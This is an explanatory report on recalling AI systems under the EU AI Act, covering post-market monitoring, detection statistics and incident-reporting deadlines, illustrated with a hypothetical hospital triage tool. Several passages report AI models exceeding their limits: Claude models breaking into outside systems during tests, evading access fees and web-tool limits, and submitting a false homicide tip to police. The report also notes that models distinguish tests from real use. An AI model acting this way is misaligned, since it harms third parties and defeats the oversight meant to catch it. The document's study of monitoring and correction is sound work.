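# Post-market monitoring and incident reporting as triggers for recalling AI systems

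## What it means to recall an AI system

A recall is an attempt to get a product back, or out of use, once people already have it. Recalls are a routine part of product safety. EU countries exchange more than 2,000 alerts a year about dangerous non-food products, and about half concern recalls from consumers, according to the European Commission's *Recall process from A to Z* (2021), a guide for companies and national authorities. An AI system, like a toaster, can need recalling because it proves dangerous in use. But an AI system is software, so it may run on somebody else's computer, change quickly and exist in an unknown number of copies.

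Most of the evidence for such a recall comes from post-market monitoring and incident reporting. In post-market monitoring, the company that sells a system systematically collects and analyzes data on how it performs after release. Incident reporting means notifying that company and a regulator of harm.

### A triage tool in 400 hospitals

In an invented but realistic case, a software company sells a triage tool to 400 hospitals in several EU countries. When a patient arrives at the emergency department, a nurse enters vital signs and a few notes, and the tool ranks the people waiting by urgency. In March the company ships version 5, which ranks patients too low if they have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but no fever. The tool doesn't crash or show an error message, and each hospital sees perhaps three such patients a month.

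The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, names the role of everyone involved. The European Commission's online text of *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, for payment or free. Here the provider is the software company. Each hospital is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. If 150 of the hospitals bought the tool from a reseller of medical-records software, the Act calls that reseller a distributor. The reseller matters here because only it knows which hospitals those are. The regulator is the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale and can order companies to correct or remove them.

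If the provider built its tool on another developer's language model, it is a downstream provider under the Act, and the fault may lie in that model, which the provider does not control.

### Recall, withdrawal and lesser measures

Article 3 defines the recall of an AI system as any measure aimed at returning it to the provider, or at "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. Withdrawal aims to keep systems that are still in the supply chain from reaching the market. If the triage company only withdraws version 5, a 401st hospital cannot buy it, but the first 400 keep using it. In everyday speech, people say that a company has "withdrawn" a chatbot when it has switched the chatbot off for existing customers, which is closer to a recall under the Act's definitions.

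Ordinary product law defines recall more narrowly than the AI Act does. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), which sets rules for policing products from toys to electrical appliances, uses the word only for measures aimed at "the return of a product" from its end user. That definition suits physical goods such as prams, but it would mean very little for software, since a hospital that sends a program back may still have a copy. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how governments and companies halt AI systems, points out that the AI Act's wider definition extends the authorities' removal powers to systems already in operation.

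Both laws define a recall by its aim, so a letter asking 400 hospitals to uninstall version 5 is a recall even if 60 of them never act on it. According to the Commission's recall guide, companies generally recover a low share of recalled consumer products, because buyers do not hear of the recall or do not respond. Hospitals are easier to find than consumers, but someone still has to check that they have uninstalled the software.

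Disabling an AI system means making its software stop working where it is. The Act does not define the term separately and uses it in two ways. Article 3 treats disabling as one form of recall, while the European Commission's text of *Article 20* lists it as an option alongside recall. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that a high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". High-risk systems are those in the categories subject to the Act's main safety duties, including hiring, credit and medical devices. A workable reading is that disabling is the technical act, and recall is the whole effort to get a system out of use everywhere.

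Rollback, a software engineering term that the Act does not define, means replacing the current version of a system with an earlier one. *AI Application Operations* (2026) describes how engineers prepare for it by first giving a new version to a small share of users, or running it in parallel without acting on its outputs, and then using the measured results to decide whether to extend it to everyone or go back. For the triage company, returning to version 4 may be the quickest fix, provided that version 4 still works with the hospitals' other software and had no worse fault. Under Article 20, this would most naturally count as bringing the system into conformity, because the hospitals keep using the tool. Under US vehicle law, by contrast, a repair by software update also counts as a recall.

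Corrective action is the umbrella term. In the 2019 regulation, it means action to end a breach of the rules, whether an authority requires it or the company takes it voluntarily. A broader definition suits AI, covering any step that removes or reduces a risk found after release. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, sort the options for advanced AI models into five groups: restrictions on particular users, caps on how often people can call the model, limits on its capabilities or features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. Many real responses to incidents are relatively mild. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a classification of such responses, includes one by OpenAI, which was criticized for how ChatGPT handled users in distress and then changed the chatbot's answers on personal problems and added reminders to take a break.

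Applied to the triage tool, the measures come apart most clearly when existing users and new buyers stand side by side.

| Measure | The 400 hospitals with version 5 | A hospital that wants to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Keep using it; nurses check for sepsis themselves | Can buy it, with the warning |
| Feature restriction | Keep using it, but get no ranking for patients with a possible infection | Can buy the restricted version |
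| Rollback | Go back to version 4 | Receives version 4 |
| Withdrawal | Keep using version 5 | Cannot buy it |
| Disabling | Find that the tool no longer works; nurses rank patients by hand | Can still buy it, unless the company also withdraws it |
| Recall | Return it, remove it or have it disabled, while the company tracks who has done so | Can still buy it, unless the company also withdraws it |

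The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, left the definitions of recall and withdrawal unchanged but postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems, including those of Article 20. These obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, and on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. If version 5 failed in December 2026, the company's duties to correct it would have to come from other law, mainly the rules on medical devices.

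### Where the software runs

How much of a recall the provider can carry out alone depends on how it distributed the system.

Suppose first that the triage tool is a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers and receives data from the hospitals over the internet. The provider can then roll back, restrict or disable it for all 400 hospitals by changing one installation. The hospitals don't have to do anything to make the change, but they do have to adjust to it. This kind of control can also affect more users than intended. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone.

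If each hospital has installed a copy on its own machines, the provider can publish a corrected version and ask hospitals to install it, but 400 IT departments have to act. Some will have postponed version 5 and never had the fault. Others will have connected the tool to their records system in ways that make removal slow. Unless the provider built in a remote switch, it has to carry out the recall largely by writing to hospitals and following up, and reaching every copy is hard.

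When software is built into a device, a recall may involve the physical product, as in the older meaning of the word. If the same ranking program ran inside a bedside monitor that also displays heart rate and oxygen, an update to the monitor might be able to disable it. Otherwise, a technician would have to visit or the monitor would have to go back to the factory, and the ward would lose a working instrument along with the faulty software. The monitor's manufacturer and the program's developer may also be different companies, which would then have to agree on what to do.

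Open-weight models are the hardest to recall. Anyone can download their trained parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and run them without the developer. The developer can withdraw a model by taking down its own download page, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, states that nobody can recall them after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the reasons: copies spread quickly and irreversibly, no one can monitor them centrally, and many are modified and redistributed several times, often across borders. Whether the weights are released deliberately or leaked, developers are in effect unable to decommission what others build with them, according to the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025).

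Some products built on open weights can still be recalled. If the triage company had downloaded such a model and sold its own tool on top, it could recall the tool from its customers. But if a hospital had downloaded the model and built a tool for itself, the only way to reach it would be to publish a warning and hope that somebody there read it. EU lawmakers partly accepted this limit in their 2026 amendment. Its new ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent calls for corrective measures that are reasonable given how a provider released the system, and names open-source release as an example.

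### From first signal to return to service

The triage company cannot rely on tests to catch the fault before release. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) explains that patient populations and other data shift over time, users change their behaviour in response to a system, and people put it to unplanned uses. General-purpose models are also harder to test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed until after release.

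O'Brien and colleagues borrow a four-stage cycle from cybersecurity for handling released models that turn out to be dangerous: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. For a recall, the period between monitoring and execution should be divided more finely, because different people act in it and each can delay the others. Once a system is in use, six steps follow in order.

1. Signal. A signal is a pattern in field data suggesting that a system may be causing harm, before anyone has established the cause. Three late sepsis cases in one hospital look like bad luck. Across 400 hospitals there are about 1,200 such patients a month, and a provider that collects outcomes from all of them can see that waiting times for this group rose in March. A signal can also come from outside, through a nurse's complaint or a newspaper story.

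2. Report. A hospital tells the provider, and the provider tells the authority. If a patient has died, the event may be a serious incident in the Act's sense, and legal deadlines then govern how fast the report must go in.

3. Judgement. Someone has to decide whether version 5 caused the delays or whether, say, a staffing shortage did, and how bad the harm could become. Article 20 will require the provider to investigate the causes of a risk immediately, together with the hospital that reported it. Certainty is not the threshold for action. The duty to correct begins when the provider has "reason to consider" that the system breaches the Act.

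4. Decision or order. The provider may choose to act, in which case the recall is voluntary, or an authority with the power to do so may order it. A hospital need not wait for either. Once the high-risk duties apply, the Act will oblige a deployer to suspend use when it has reason to think that the system presents a risk.

5. Execution. The provider notifies the reseller and the hospitals, and the chosen measure takes effect at each site. Execution includes the fallback, since an emergency department that loses its triage tool at midnight still has patients to rank. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to arrange substitutes in advance, either less capable systems or human operators, and to contact safety-critical customers first. They worry that companies will grow less willing to shut models down as more customers come to depend on them. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours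 and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before many users had built anything on either.

6. Return to service. The provider repairs the system, tests the repair and restores it, perhaps at ten hospitals before the other 390. Anthropic brought its two models back in stages, ending on 1 July 2026, after it had trained a filter against the method of bypassing the models' safeguards that the government had cited. Legislators have paid little attention to this step. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, from statutes to company policies, and found none with a complete account of when a halted system may resume.

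Switching the tool back on does not undo what version 5 did in the meantime. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that withdrawing an AI system leaves behind skewed decisions and routines that relied on it, and names public-service triage among the critical areas. In the hospitals, someone would have to trace the patients the tool ranked too low. Managers who had cut triage nurses because the tool worked well would have to find replacements.

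Most harmful incidents do not lead anyone to halt the AI system. Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently code about 1,400 recorded cases of AI harm, and they found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 cases that remained after screening. That figure includes many harms that a recall would not have remedied. In the cases where somebody could have stopped the system but nobody did, what was missing was mostly the legal authority to intervene for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and for systems that act on their own.

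## How monitoring detects harm after release

A fault like the one in the triage tool becomes visible only when somebody gathers cases from many hospitals. Providers learn of harm mainly from their own logs, deployers' logs, complaints, outside testers, and journalists or courts, and each has its own gaps and delays.

### Where the evidence comes from

A company that hosts its model can record every request and response. There are too many for people to read, so the company runs classifiers, programs that sort conversations or actions into categories such as ordinary use and possible misuse. Some classifiers work in real time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that checks whether a model is trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. If so, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts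 a human. Companies also run classifiers over stored transcripts, sometimes months later.

A search of stored transcripts can miss incidents if it leaves out relevant transcripts. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic searched transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. It searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed some transcripts with internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth break-in, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass for signs such as web addresses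 flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Provider logs record what the system did but rarely what happened next. A transcript can show that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, but not whether the user took it. The triage company's log records each patient's rank but not the patient's outcome. If the software runs on the customer's own machines, the provider may have no log at all. Classifiers can also be off where people assume they are on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports one such lapse.

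Deployers often know what happened after a system made its decision. A hospital knows which patients had sepsis and how long they waited for treatment, and a bank knows which borrowers defaulted. Their records can therefore expose a wrong decision that looked normal when the system made it. This evidence is available only once the outcome is known, which takes hours for sepsis and perhaps years for a loan. Some outcomes are never known, since an employer does not find out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

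Complaints can reveal harms that nobody thought to build a classifier for. They can arrive the same day the harm occurs, but only if the person notices it, suspects the AI system and knows where to report it. A patient who waited too long, for example, may not know that software ranked the queue. Most under-reporting probably happens because one of these conditions isn't met.

Outside testers can find a problem before it hurts a customer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. This rate is a poor guide to how often customers would see such behaviour, because the task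 was hacking, the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

Outsiders with no testing role can also help detect problems. In April 2026, a tip led Anthropic to contractors who had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and were using its models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that this route had been open for several weeks and that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, so nearly all of the delay was in detection.

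Journalists sometimes reveal what a company already knows. During a security test in May 2026, Google's Gemini model guessed its way into the websites of three real companies. According to a summary accompanying Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), The Verge reported in September that Google did not disclose this until the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. Court cases are usually slower still, because someone must first suffer harm and then sue, but a court can force a company to hand over internal messages and logs that no other outsider would see. Reporters and lawyers pick striking cases, so their findings are a poor guide to how common a harm is.

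### What the AI Act requires

Article 72 of the AI Act makes monitoring a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems. Its original wording, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's online edition of the law, *Art. 72 AI Act*, requires them to collect, document and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" throughout a system's lifetime, so just receiving complaints would not be enough. The data, which may come from deployers or other sources, must allow the provider to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also study how its system interacts with other AI systems. The effort can be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

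The article exempts the sensitive operational data of deployers that are law-enforcement authorities. A company that sells face recognition to the police may therefore never receive data on cases in which its system identified the wrong person. Evidence of those errors would have to come from complaints, journalists and courts.

Under Article 26(5), a deployer must monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions for use and, where relevant, pass information back to the provider. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider first, and immediately. How much this monitoring detects depends heavily on the instructions. If the triage company's manual has no instruction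 to record how long sepsis patients wait, a hospital can follow it faithfully and still not collect the figure that would reveal the problem with version 5.

Neither article specifies how much data a provider must gather or what result should trigger action. The original Act told the European Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, with a list of required elements, by 2 February 2026. An amendment of July 2026 instead requires the Commission to publish guidance, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Lawmakers wanted to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisations. A provider must still write a plan and include it in its technical documentation. But two makers of triage tools could now define a "delayed patient" differently, and an authority would struggle to compare their figures.

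The timetable weakens the duties further for now. The amendment postponed Article 26 along with the other high-risk duties. Article 72 still applies from 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 72 has almost nothing to apply to yet. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start will stay outside the Act's high-risk regime unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For the triage company, medical-device law has its own monitoring rules.

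### Why rare harms stay hidden

A system that has caused no known harm may not have been used enough for harm to appear. If each use causes harm with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* uses in a row without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

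One hospital sees about 36 patients a year who have sepsis without fever. If none of them is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 8 percent. All 400 hospitals together see 1,200 such patients in a month, and if none of those is harmed, the rate could be no higher than about 0.25 percent. When a system is used very heavily, even a large test can miss a rate of harm that would affect many people. If 10,000 test conversations cause no harm, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 15,000 harms a day for a chatbot with 50 million daily conversations.

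The rule also assumes that people notice and report every harm. If they report only 1 percent, the bound after *n* uses without a report is about 300/*n*, which is a hundred times weaker.

Under-reporting matters most when each deployer looks only at its own cases. If a chatbot causes one harm per million conversations, has 50 million conversations a day across 500 deployers of equal size, and people report 1 percent of the harms, each deployer receives an average of one report every 1,000 days. Pooling the reports from all 500 would show one every two days.

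| | All 500 deployers together | One deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 50 million a day | 100,000 a day |
| Harms | 50 a day | One every 10 days |
| Reports | One every 2 days | One every 1,000 days |

Pooling reports from all 500 deployers cuts the average wait for a first report from nearly three years to two days, although about 100 harms occur for every report on average, with or without pooling. After a year without pooling, about 150 of the deployers would have received a report, and most of those would have just one, which is easy to dismiss as a fluke. A provider that collected the reports from every deployer would have around 180.

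The 1 percent reporting rate is illustrative. If people reported 10 percent of harms, the pool would receive a report about every five hours, while a single deployer would still wait about 100 days for one. The calculation also assumes that deployers forward the reports they receive. If a deployer settles complaints privately with its customers, those reports don't reach the pool.

### When a rise in reports should raise an alarm

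Most products attract some complaints in a normal week, so a monitoring team needs a rule for deciding which weeks to investigate. Suppose the triage company averages 4 reports a week of wrongly ranked patients. If the reports arrive independently, their weekly number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for such counts, and 10 or more will arrive by chance in about 0.8 percent of weeks. An alarm set at 10 would therefore give a false alarm about once every two and a half years.

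With an alarm threshold of 10 reports a week, a regulator watching 200 products that each normally draw 4 would face one or two false alarms every week, or more than 80 a year, each of which would need investigating. Raising the threshold to 12 reduces false alarms to about one every five or six weeks, but real faults then take longer to detect. If a fault doubles a product's true rate to 8 reports a week, the regulator would detect it after three and a half weeks on average with a threshold of 10, and after about nine weeks with a threshold of 12.

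A weekly threshold also ignores earlier weeks. If the company receives 8, 9 and 7 reports in three successive weeks, no week reaches 10, yet the total is 24 where 12 would be normal. Sequential tests use the accumulated evidence. In the triage case, such a test could compare, after each week, whether the reports fit better with the normal rate of 4 a week or a doubled rate of 8. A week with *x* reports multiplies the odds in favour of the doubled rate by 2ˣ × e⁻⁴. A normal week of 4 multiplies them by about 0.3, and a week of 8 by about 4.7. The counts from the three weeks above are roughly 100 times as likely under the doubled rate as under the normal one.

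If the company raises the alarm whenever this ratio reaches 100, its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 percent, however many weeks it keeps checking. The fixed threshold of 10 gives a 35 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year of weekly checks.

The sequential test can be slow to detect a fault that appears late. A long run of normal weeks pushes the ratio far below 1, so when a fault then appears, as in March, the ratio has to climb back before the alarm sounds. A common remedy, the cumulative sum chart, never lets the ratio fall below its starting value. It reacts faster to late faults, but it does not guarantee a low chance of any false alarm over the product's whole life. Its users instead choose an acceptable average time between false alarms.

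### Reports without a count of uses

All of these tests assume that the normal number of reports is known and stable, and for AI systems it often isn't. The number of reports depends on the number of uses, the rate of harm per use and the share of harms that people report. If weekly reports rise from 4 to 10, the software may have become more dangerous, the company may have sold it to many more hospitals, or a newspaper story may have prompted nurses to report cases they wouldn't have reported before. A fall is just as ambiguous, since people stop reporting when their reports lead to no action.

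Incident reports alone do not show the rate of harm per use, because they do not include the number of uses. A product with 100 reports can be safer than one with 10 if it is used a thousand times as much. The provider of a hosted system can count its uses, which supplies part of the missing information. A regulator or researcher with only the reports cannot, and even the developer may not know how often installed copies or open-weight models are used. Databases of medical-device problems and car crashes also lack the number of uses.

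Sampling conversations can reveal problems that nobody has reported. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic worked with outside groups including METR and a laboratory at the University of Oxford. The researchers wrote a fixed set of questions, and Claude read a sample of conversations and answered the questions for each one. Because the size of the sample is known, the researchers can calculate how often a problem appears in it.

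Random sampling detects fairly common problems better than rare ones. If one conversation in a million goes badly wrong, a random sample of a million has a 37 percent chance of containing no such case, and a sample of about 3 million lowers that chance to 5 percent. The model that reads the conversations also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 3 million would produce about 300 false flags alongside three real cases, and humans would have to sort them.

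### Records that nobody kept

Some business customers sign zero-retention contracts, under which the provider generally does not store prompts or answers after delivering the response. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. A real-time classifier can still work under such a contract because it acts before the data are deleted, but a provider that later discovers a new kind of harm cannot search those conversations to count earlier cases. In August, Anthropic was able to find the January break-in only because it still had the transcripts.

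Once the AI Act's postponed duties apply, providers and deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data-protection law, provides otherwise. Six months is shorter than the gap between that break-in and its discovery, and far shorter than the 1,000 days that a single deployer would wait for its first report in the example above. By then, a deployer that kept only the minimum would have deleted the evidence of most of the earlier harms.

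Privacy law also restricts what goes into the records. To find out whether a hiring tool rejects more applicants of one ethnic group, someone needs to know the applicants' ethnicity, which EU law treats as especially sensitive. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The European Union's 2026 amendment extended this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. Providers of high-risk systems, for example, may use the data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. The amendment does not oblige the newly included companies to look for bias.

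The amendment also allows the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for general-purpose models, to order companies to retain data needed to check compliance. This power covers AI systems under the Office's direct supervision, mainly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that are part of very large online platforms. Such an order can prevent further deletion but cannot recover logs that have already been deleted.

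### The false police tip

Detection can be slow even when a company runs the system itself. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites during the company's own evaluations and internal use. In some cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In others, it got around a token or a fee that restricted access to data, used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool, or submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact".

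Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026, the model landed on a page about an unsolved homicide and used a Philadelphia police tip form to write that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's instructions prohibited actions such as logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but did not rule out submitting forms.

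Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. By then it had published the results of its search through 481 million transcripts for incidents as serious as the break-ins. The police learned of the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, although a note in Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

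Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the false tip in their records only after Anthropic contacted them. It had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator. This limited the damage, but it also removed the most likely source of a complaint. An organisation that receives false information from an AI system may have no reason to suspect an AI sent it, and so would not know to report an AI incident.

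A similar fault in a customer's product could go unnoticed for more or less than seventy-two days. Anthropic had the transcript of this run and could read it without a customer's cooperation, which should have made detection easier. But a company may watch its customers' traffic more closely than its own tests, and a customer may notice odd behaviour that nobody would see during an automated test run. Detection also depends on the kind of action. A classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment probably would not flag a model that fills in a form on a page it was supposed to visit.

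Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that the company also built tools that blocked all the described cases in testing. The company already knew about those cases, so the result is little evidence of how the tools would handle unfamiliar ones. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the voluntary disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

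## What must be reported, to whom and how fast

Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip voluntarily, and probably no AI law required it to. Reporting duties mostly begin once an AI system has done serious harm, and the tip, which landed in a spam folder, did not. The most detailed duty is in Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Because of the 2026 postponement, it will have little practical effect before December 2027. Separate rules for developers of the most capable models already apply in the EU and California, and New York's start in January 2027.

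### Four kinds of serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident in Article 3(49), which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* reproduces and interprets. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four outcomes:

- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
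- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The draft suggests thresholds for what counts as "serious". Harm to health counts if, for example, it prolongs a hospital stay or requires unplanned treatment to prevent lasting damage. Damage to property counts if the property can no longer serve its purpose and the loss exceeds 5 percent of the purchase price. For fundamental rights, the draft limits the reporting duty to significant, large-scale interference, such as a hiring tool that excludes candidates by ethnicity, so one unfair rejection would not be enough. This spares authorities many individual complaints, but someone has to notice a pattern before it can be reported, and a single employer often has too few applicants to do so.

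The word "indirectly" matters because many AI systems harm people through somebody else's decision. In one of the draft's examples, a system misreads a medical image, a physician relies on the result and makes a wrong diagnosis, and the patient is harmed. The provider must still report the incident, even though the physician made the diagnosis. The test is whether the harm would have occurred, or probably would have, without the malfunction.

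The draft includes harm from foreseeable misuse but excludes harm from wrong and unexpected use. A nurse who trusts the triage tool's low ranking of a septic patient is using the tool as intended. If the nurse had entered another patient's vital signs, the harm would probably count as user error. Over-reliance is harder to classify, because a provider can foresee that busy staff will stop checking the rankings and would struggle to call that unexpected.

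These readings are provisional because they rest on draft guidance. The Act required the guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission missed that deadline. According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the draft came out on 26 September 2025 and companies could comment until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by early December. The draft still has blanks in place of some examples.

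### Fifteen days, ten days or two

The European Commission's *Article 73*, as amended in July 2026, requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. For a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link, and the limit is 10 days.

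Providers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The same limit applies to a "widespread infringement", which is broadly an unlawful practice that harms people's shared interests in several EU countries. The draft guidance adds that the infringement must be a serious incident. Providers have ten days to report a death, so they could have less time to report a hiring tool that rejected women in three countries.

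A provider that cannot finish its investigation in time may send an incomplete report and follow it with a complete one. This option helps most with infrastructure incidents, where engineers may not know within two days whether the damage is irreversible. The provider sends either report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. That authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and national authorities must notify the Commission immediately.

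The Act is less clear about when the reporting period starts. Under Article 73, it runs from the day on which "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. Suppose an AI safety component in a lift fails and injures a passenger on 1 March. The building's owner, who is the deployer, knows the same day but tells the manufacturer only on 12 March. The manufacturer must report by 16 March, four days later, if the period starts when the owner becomes aware, but has until 27 March if it starts only when the manufacturer does.

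The draft guidance favours the later date, because it describes all three limits as running from the provider's awareness. It transfers the provider's duties to the deployer only when the deployer cannot reach the provider, for instance because the provider has not answered within 24 hours. The owner would still be at fault, because the draft interprets a deployer's duty to inform the provider "immediately" as meaning within 24 hours. So the person who first learns of the harm has a duty to pass it on if they work for a deployer, but not if they are a patient, passenger or rejected applicant.

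This reading is fairer to providers, but it also favours those with poor complaints channels, because they become aware of fewer incidents and so have to report fewer. The duty to monitor systems actively is supposed to prevent this, and how well it works will depend on whether authorities check the monitoring itself.

None of the reporting deadlines covers the time before anyone notices an incident. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after discovering it, which would have met a 15-day deadline, but the tip had gone unnoticed for more than two months before that.

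### Where other laws take over

Much of the physical harm that AI systems cause will not be reported under Article 73 of the AI Act. If a high-risk system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, the Act requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights, to an authority that each country chooses for the purpose. The provider reports deaths and injuries under medical-device law.

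If version 5 of the triage tool delayed treatment and a patient with sepsis died, the company would report the death under the device rules. If the tool also ranked patients of one ethnic group too low across many hospitals, the company would have to report that separately under the AI Act, possibly to a different authority. Each authority could then see only part of the fault. The draft's example of indirect harm, a misread medical image, would usually fall under this exception too, because software that analyses such images for diagnosis is generally a medical device.

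A similar exception covers providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. The draft applies it to many financial firms and to AI that helps run energy, water and traffic systems, so Article 73's two-day limit for infrastructure will seldom apply to the AI systems that run infrastructure. Some of those laws set shorter deadlines than Article 73. The EU's main cybersecurity directive, for example, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month after that.

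Article 73 does not cover cars or aircraft. The 2026 amendment also removed machinery, although the Commission must write matching duties into machinery law by August 2028. Article 73 therefore mostly covers discrimination and other breaches of rights, plus physical harm from products such as lifts and toys. This division makes sense because other safety laws cover rights breaches least. But the Article 73 reports alone will give an incomplete picture of how AI systems hurt people.

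### What Article 73 can require today

As with the monitoring duty in Article 72, the European Union's 2026 amendment left Article 73's start date at 2 August 2026, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* also gives. Providers must therefore already report serious incidents, at least formally.

In practice, nobody seems to have to file a report yet, because the postponed rules on which systems are high-risk do not apply before December 2027. The grace period for systems already on the market also supports this reading, since it covers every system on sale in December 2026 until its design changes significantly. Neither the amendment nor Article 73 states this conclusion, but a regulator that demanded a report today would have to argue against the wording of both. Providers can still report voluntarily.

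The grace period could last a long time because it depends on when the provider sold the first unit of a given type and model. If the triage company sold its first copy in June 2028, Article 73 would still not cover a copy of the same tool that a hospital bought in 2032, unless the tool was intended for public authorities.

Whether software that changes every few months keeps its exemption will depend on which updates count as a significant change in design, and the amendment's explanation of the rule contains no test for this. This could discourage some repairs, because a provider that retrained its model to fix a fault might lose the exemption and take on the full set of high-risk duties, but would keep it if it added a warning to the manual instead.

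The amendment also changed who receives some reports. Under the new Article 75(1a), providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's direct supervision will report to the Office instead of a national authority, with the same deadlines. The Office must then promptly inform the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a chatbot company with a representative in Ireland harmed job applicants in Portugal, the new paragraph would require the Office to inform the Irish authority, but would not require it to inform the Portuguese one.

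### Rules for the most capable models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty, which is already in force. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm, to track and document serious incidents. They must report these incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", but the Act doesn't set a deadline in days.

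The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. It is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance, and OpenAI signed it in 2025. According to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Code's Commitment 9 allows two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day category has no counterpart in the Article 3(49) definition. It includes the theft of a model's weights, which is irreversible even though it may not hurt anyone at first.

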